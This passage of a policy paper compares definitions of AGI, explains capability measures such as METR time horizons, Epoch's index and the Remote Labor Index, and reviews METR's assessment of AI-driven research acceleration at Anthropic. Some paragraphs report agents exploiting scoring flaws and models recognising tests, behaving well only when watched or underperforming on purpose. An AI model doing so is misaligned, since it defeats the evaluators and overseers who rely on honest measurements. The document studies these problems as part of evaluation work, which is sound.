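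This measure has its own problems. A single zero would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the score, even if the model stayed the same. The geometric mean is also too sensitive to improvement in the weakest domain. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean without the substitution would rise from 0 to about 54.

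Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, so the objection to averages does not affect their definition. The objection matters when someone reads a score of 57% as "more than halfway", or writes a rule with a threshold of 80%, which a system with no long-term memory could meet.

Planners do better to look at the separate scores. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten mental faculties, with no overall average. For each faculty, it would show what share of adults the system outperforms on the same tasks, based on a representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

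### The claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for their university, explains that they hold machines to no higher standard than people hold each other. A person can be generally intelligent without knowing everything, and people misremember things and make errors.

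Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. In one test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require for AGI because few people achieve it. They judged that frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and the mathematical proofs later in the year suggest that AI is reaching the third in at least one field.

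Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high test scores do not establish. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently. An official who checked only how often the ratings matched would miss this difference.

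Two of their other arguments are weaker. They play down AI's mathematical successes as the rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems, but that description is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that estimate concerns the effects of deployment, not capability.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the *Nature* article's functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of behaving in the right ways. This dispute matters to philosophers, but a labour ministry can set it aside because clerks can lose their jobs to software whether or not it thinks.

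In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered (Kahn, 2026). He added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable, and later put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Few researchers would accept Fridman's test for AGI, because a company can succeed without most of the abilities people have.

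Huang declared again in September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

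### One system under different definitions

Huang and Brockman did not say what they meant, so it helps to test GPT-6 Astra against each definition. OpenAI has since released newer versions, but this one has unusually good public evidence. Wu (2026) collects its scores in a Chinese commentary, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

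| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | They thought earlier models already qualified |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | It still fails much of the office and professional work in tests |
| Occupational, "every task" wording | No | It cannot do physical work |
| Cognitive (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unknown | Nobody has published a score |
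| Levels, with "Competent" as AGI | Arguable | The answer depends on which tasks count |
| AI research automation | Unknown from outside | OpenAI holds most of the evidence |
| Transformative effect | No | Economic growth has not multiplied |

All these verdicts concern the same model at the same time, so further testing would resolve only some of the disagreement. Aguilera Briones similarly examined the claim that AI was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition that let the claimant choose the tasks.

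Under a seventh approach, the verdict changed within months. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and his ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the goal itself. When Chollet's team released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51%, against 100% for people, according to *Tycho* (2026). The best verified score among models released up to June was 1.52%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

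Even so, Wu reports that the organisation behind the benchmark said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A government that had tied its emergency plan to this test in the spring would have had to decide within six months whether to activate the plan, and which of the two scores counted. A usable definition therefore has to specify the software around the model.

### How to choose

Aguilera Briones has a procedure for judging definitions, called DAF-AGI, which grades each one on five criteria:

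- Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- Does the definition require breadth, over a range of tasks fixed in advance?
- Does it say whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it say exactly whom or what the system has to match?
- Will results stay comparable when someone revises the test?

A separate audit by Aguilera Briones grades definitions on five questions: who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions each get the top grade on three questions, while OpenAI's charter gets the middle grade on all five. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and graded them alone, so the grades are one informed opinion. The questions are more useful than the grades, and an official can apply them to any definition in an afternoon.

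Whether a definition is testable depends partly on who does the testing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone can assess a model by their method, but it specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two assessors could reach different totals. A government that wanted to rely on the method would have to fix the questions, keep them secret from developers and pay an independent body to run the test. To test a definition based on the automation of AI research, the government would first have to get access to companies' internal records, through law or negotiation.

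The people who announce AGI often gain from the announcement. Huxiu (2026), in *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来*, notes that Huang's September post placed the claim between the number of Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and the number of Nvidia chips about to come online. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions "political instruments", because each directs attention to what the company sells. Critics have commitments too. Gary Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and the reply he co-wrote to the *Nature* article cites it as a standard that current systems fail. An interested party that chooses the test for AGI should not also judge whether a system has passed it.

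The choice of definition should depend mostly on the decision it will inform. Aguilera Briones observes that false alarms are tolerable in a definition meant to trigger precautions but not in one that settles legal rights. A government can therefore use several definitions at once. A labour ministry should start from the occupational definitions and test AI on the jobs common in its own country. A regulator worried about sudden acceleration should watch AI research automation, even though the evidence is poor, because the other measures may change too late. A finance ministry should use the transformative definition in its long-range scenarios.

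Security agencies can plan without defining AGI, since the abilities they worry about may arrive before it. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie their safeguards to particular abilities. Specific abilities are easier to test for than AGI, and an executive cannot reach them just by changing the definition.

Other ministries have good reason to do the same in any document that commits them to act. A promise to "expand retraining when AGI arrives" gives officials nothing to check. A ministry could instead promise to expand it when independent tests show that AI agents complete 80% of a sample of tasks from the country's ten largest clerical occupations, without supervision and at less than half the wage cost. These numbers are only illustrative, but ministers could debate them and auditors could check whether they had been met.

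A list of separate abilities can still miss breadth, which is what makes AGI different from earlier automation. When software replaces bookkeepers, they can retrain for other office work, as long as AI has not learned that work too. A labour or finance ministry therefore needs a measure of breadth alongside its list, such as the share of occupations in which AI has passed the test. If that share rises quickly, retraining people from one office job to another will stop working, even if nobody has agreed to call the system AGI.

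## Measuring what present systems can do

A ministry that promises to act when AI agents complete 80% of a sample of clerical tasks needs a test, and will usually start from existing ones. METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects, and Google DeepMind researchers have designed a way to compare AI systems with a broad sample of adults. The same model can appear close to human level on one of these measures and far from it on another.

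### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The version that METR used until November 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take many hours, and a program scores each result automatically. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fill in several details:

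1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent. About four people usually attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate.
2. METR runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
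3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and the first logarithm is natural. A more capable agent has a higher *α*. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero.

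Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a reported 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and a reported 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 80%, the log-odds are log(4), or 1.39. There are 3.36 doublings between 70 and 719 minutes, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.36, or about 0.41. A four-hour task is 1.58 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are 0.41 × 1.58, or about 0.65, which is a 66% chance of success.

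A manager who needs work to be right 80% of the time should therefore plan around 70-minute tasks, not 12-hour ones. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 66% is an average over four-hour tasks of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore predictable on some tasks and unpredictable on others, and Narayanan's argument about reliability depends on this distinction.

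The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A batch of a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a manager could split it among a thousand people. The professionals whom METR times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a 12-hour horizon covers less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

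### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of the time | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

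METR revised its tasks and method during this period, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the horizon grew about 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, about one every three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Because the doubling time varies with the period measured, any quoted figure should include the dates it covers.

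The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons changed much more. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. In March 2026, METR estimated that noise in the human times might make the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too long, though it could not rule out anything from no effect to 60%. Because these corrections go in opposite directions, officials have no good reason to adjust a published horizon up or down, but should treat it as uncertain by a factor of about two.

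Equal multiples on METR's chart are not equal increases in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared these estimates with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in 2024 may have been easier than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

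Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that, unlike the Celsius scale, no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. An analyst can usually defend the claim that one model is better than another, but the claim that AI improved twice as much this year as last year may be true on one scale and false on another.

### Why the best models are hard to measure

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when the agent succeeds on some long tasks and fails on others. Once it passes most of them, a handful of results determine where the success curve crosses 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as the reason for the huge interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and adds that METR has more often had to guess how long its longest tasks take humans. METR enlarged the task set in January 2026 but still had relatively few tasks hard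 enough for the newest models. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

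METR has since relied more on developers. It said its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten working days. In November it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this largely on a contest in training a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary before METR approved it. METR discloses these arrangements, but a regulator should not treat such an assessment as wholly independent of the company's evidence.

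On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements focused on abilities useful for AI research. The paper concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

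Two tasks are a small sample of "judgement", but there is good reason to expect the pattern. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is also when testing is cheapest. Developers therefore improve models fastest on the work that is easiest to measure. To test other kinds of work, METR has to pay experts to read and grade each result, and the experts may disagree.

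### Capability indices

A capability index avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

where *p* is the expected score, *C* the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together.

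Suppose model X scores 90% on an old benchmark and 40% on a new one, while model Y was tested only on the new one and scores 60%. The fit places Y above X and can be used to estimate Y's score on the old benchmark. Epoch can therefore retire saturated benchmarks and add harder ones without starting a new scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both the old and the new.

The drawback is that the units have no meaning outside the index, so a labour ministry cannot tell from a score of 160 which jobs are at risk. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR ties its scale to human working time, whereas Epoch gives up that interpretation to combine more kinds of test.

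Anthropic calculates its own version from internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had broken the earlier trend. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that the size of the break depends heavily on which model starts the new trend. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, and the blogger thought the jump was probably an outlier.

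The blogger also converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours. METR's later estimate for an early version of the model had an upper limit of 55 hours. This does not refute the conversion, because METR's task set could not measure such long horizons well. But an official who sees a horizon of several days or weeks should ask whether anyone timed people on tasks of that length.

An index also has the same gaps as its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that most of its evidence for faster progress since 2024 comes from programming and mathematics. Epoch's own testing also suggests that a high score on its index does not guarantee usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

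### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which lets the model do more computation on each project. It also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

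For a labour ministry, this is the most striking recent change in any of these measures, because AI can become worthwhile for a client at quite a low success rate. Suppose a freelancer charges €500 for a project, an agent costs €20, and checking the agent's work costs €50. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer only if the result is not good enough, pays €70 plus €500 for each failure. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is about €558, so the client is better off without AI. At 41.3%, it is about €364, a saving of 27%. The client breaks even at 14%. The prices are invented, but the example shows why demand for freelancers might hardly change for years and then fall quickly. The saving also depends on cheap checking, and would disappear if each check cost €200.

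The result does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelancers' jobs, which also involve finding clients, working out what they want and revising the work after they complain. Salaried work differs even more from the projects tested because it depends on colleagues and on knowledge that isn't in a project brief. The November figure is Anthropic's own, and a typical client may not use the most expensive setting.

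### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a profile of ten faculties that planners could use to compare AI with a broad sample of adults on abilities that many jobs depend on. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic faculties.

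Burnell and colleagues want the adults in the comparison sample to work with the same instructions and tools as the system. A system that scores below the adults' median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone.

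They also set conditions for the tasks. Developers must not be able to see the questions in advance, and an independent body should audit both the questions and the results. The tasks for each faculty should come in several formats, since a model may be good at multiple choice and poor at open questions. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI sometimes fails at those. The evaluator should repeat each task and report the uncertainty, because the same system can give very different answers to the same question.

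The framework's only published profiles describe hypothetical systems, so a policy paper cannot cite it as evidence of how capable AI is now. A government can still use the framework to specify the tests it commissions. Burnell and colleagues say such tests would not replace a trial in the workflow where an organisation plans to use the system. The tests would also not measure what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, which matters as much as ability when a hospital or benefits office decides whether to trust it.

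### Signs that a score is misleading

When a benchmark saturates, scores bunch near the top and uncertainty intervals widen with each new model. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 METR tasks that take people up to four minutes, so more than a third of the task set gave almost no information about how good the model was. Because benchmarks saturate quickly, a government that writes one into a multi-year plan should budget for its replacement.

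Sarma and colleagues report **contamination**, the leak of test questions or answers into training data, across widely used benchmarks. Evaluators may suspect it when a model does much better on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, or when rewording a question lowers the model's score. They can guard against it by keeping questions secret, replacing them every month or having a computer generate them at the time of the test. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of questions that are kept secret.

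A headline figure makes uneven abilities harder to spot. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field. A general claim is therefore suspect if all its evidence comes from one field, and an official who wants to know how well a model does accountancy needs tests on accountancy.

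Test tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions, a definite end and requirements that don't change halfway through. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked only whether it worked. The writer Ramez Naam makes a much stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He says that forecasters who convert Epoch's index into METR's units get 80% horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios for that date imply only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and nine at Google.

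METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly, so some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than the tasks. Employees may also give agents work that nobody could finish, an objection Naam discusses. But even if these two problems together exaggerated the gap tenfold, agents' horizons on the companies' real work would still be only a third or a quarter of the converted figures. Naam's critique is a strong reason for planners to discount converted horizons, and a weaker reason to doubt METR's direct measurements of shorter tasks.

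The last problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that both this and exploiting loopholes in the scoring have become more common. A model might then behave well only during a safety test, or do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, and for changes in behaviour when they make the test look more like ordinary use. The first check requires access to the reasoning, which METR had for Mythos 5.1. Evaluators could still miss that a model has recognised a test if it does not write down everything that affects its answer. Since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability than a high score is that it has one.

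### What each instrument can support in a policy paper

| Instrument | A claim the evidence supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | From March 2024 to February 2026, the length of software task that the best agents complete half the time rose from minutes to roughly 12 hours. | AI can do any 12-hour piece of office work. |
| Epoch's index | One model is more capable than another across many benchmarks, and progress on them has sped up since 2024. | AI has covered a given share of the distance to AGI. |
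| Anthropic's index | Mythos Preview was well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. | Anthropic's model leads a rival's by a given number of points on Epoch's scale. |
| Remote Labor Index | The best published success rate on a set of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. | AI can replace 41% of freelancers. |
| DeepMind's framework | A test of general ability should use secret tasks that a broad sample of adults has also done. | Present models are above or below the human median. |

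Each figure should come with its date, the model, the software around it, the effort setting and who ran the test. For a time horizon, the paper should also give the success rate and the interval. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, and disagreements among the signals can be informative. For example, models that lead Epoch's index but fall short on work in Epoch's office are probably better at well-defined problems than at the whole job.

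None of these instruments covers the work of a tax office or a job centre, but METR's method would transfer to it. A ministry could collect 50 tasks from its own offices, ask four employees to do each one, and record how long they take. At an average of three hours per task, this would take 600 hours of staff time. Experienced staff could then grade the agents' results alongside their colleagues' without knowing which were which. If the ministry kept the tasks secret and repeated the exercise every few months with new models, it would soon have better evidence about its own work than any published benchmark could provide.

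## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

A ministry that keeps testing AI on its own work will know what current models can do, but not how quickly the next ones will improve. That depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a milestone was six years away at the 2024 pace of research, and a ministry expected a clear warning two years before it. If research now goes twice as fast, the milestone is three years away and the warning will come only one year before it, but passing a law or retraining a profession will still take as long as before.

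Outsiders may lose more time because companies use models internally before releasing them, and never release some at all. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) therefore lists the day most of a company's employees get a new model among the most useful dates to know.

A planner needs to find out whether AI development has sped up and whether AI is the reason. A company that speeds up by hiring more researchers has to hire again to speed up further. If better models caused the speed-up, the next models may add to it without more hiring.

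### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Developing a model takes more than writing code. Researchers also decide which experiments to run, wait for chips and interpret the results. If coding takes a share *s* of research time and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding is half of research time and becomes eight times faster, research takes 0.5 + 0.0625 of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would only double the speed. But if AI also made the other half twice as fast, the overall speedup would rise from 1.8 to 3.2. Once coding is fast, planners should watch for AI that chooses and interprets experiments well, because further gains in coding speed add little.

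Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The formula needs the speed of writing code, so this figure, which measures the amount of code, can't be put into it directly. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, engineers who already spent half their time coding could never use more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work, for instance when researchers try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

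When one input can partly replace another, economists often model output by raising each input to a power and multiplying the results. If both powers are one half, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research per person (√8). If half of the new code were padding, the increase would be only twofold (√4). Research also needs computing power. If that matters as much as labour, and AI speeds up only the labour, the speed-up for the company's research as a whole falls from 2.8 to about 1.7. The same increase in code is therefore consistent with a speed-up well below two or well above it, so an official shouldn't infer the pace of AI progress from the amount of code.

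### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try the models themselves. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its AI for the work.

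Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate combined interviews and internal evidence with an analysis of Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
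| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A planner should therefore use METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3. The milestone that was six years away would then be between two and just over four and a half years away, but only if progress on well-specified tasks carries over to it.

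METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

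In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. Under the bottleneck formula, staff could sincerely answer 12 while overall progress only doubled, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for chips. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

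Anthropic's models could have started improving faster without AI speeding up the company's research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, which shows that such training could produce an effect of this size. This explanation would also account for METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other developers were included, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up was already part of the comparison period. METR's own suggestions are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low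 or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a single jump. That doesn't separate the two explanations, because reasoning training would also produce a lasting change. The evidence that might separate them is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it could not show readers what had been removed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further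 acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot test that conclusion.

Two details of the process also matter to a government that might copy the arrangement. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That gives even an honest evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, so METR's disclosure of both points counts in its favour.

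### Anthropic's own measurements and its threshold

The November assessment went much deeper than Anthropic's earlier public evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In May METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

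METR had reason to distrust staff surveys. In its own experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but METR has found it hard to repeat the experiment because many programmers now refuse to work without AI.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because later tests of the model supported that conclusion. It objected that the report's own evidence did not support it, and that Anthropic had argued only about full automation, when AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced the researchers. The second objection matters more to planners than the flaws in the survey, because they have less time to prepare if research moves twice as fast, even if people remain in charge of the work.

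By the summer, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration itself. Its policy for managing serious risks has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than more compute or other inputs.

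In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below this threshold, writing that AI had accelerated progress "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

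Anthropic changed its position within days of the assessment. It had said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argued on November 6 that the company had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

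The policy allows this, and a rule that considers expectations can give earlier warning than one that requires proof. But an auditor can check observations against records, while expectations depend on the company's judgement of unfinished models. The comparison rate is also debatable. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained past rate, while METR compared current progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Progress that counts as a doubling in METR's comparison might therefore not count as one under Anthropic's policy.

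Anthropic has since proposed more regular reporting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute, with a snapshot of each from inside the company. The compute measure would overlap with the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

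### Pretraining loss as a second signal

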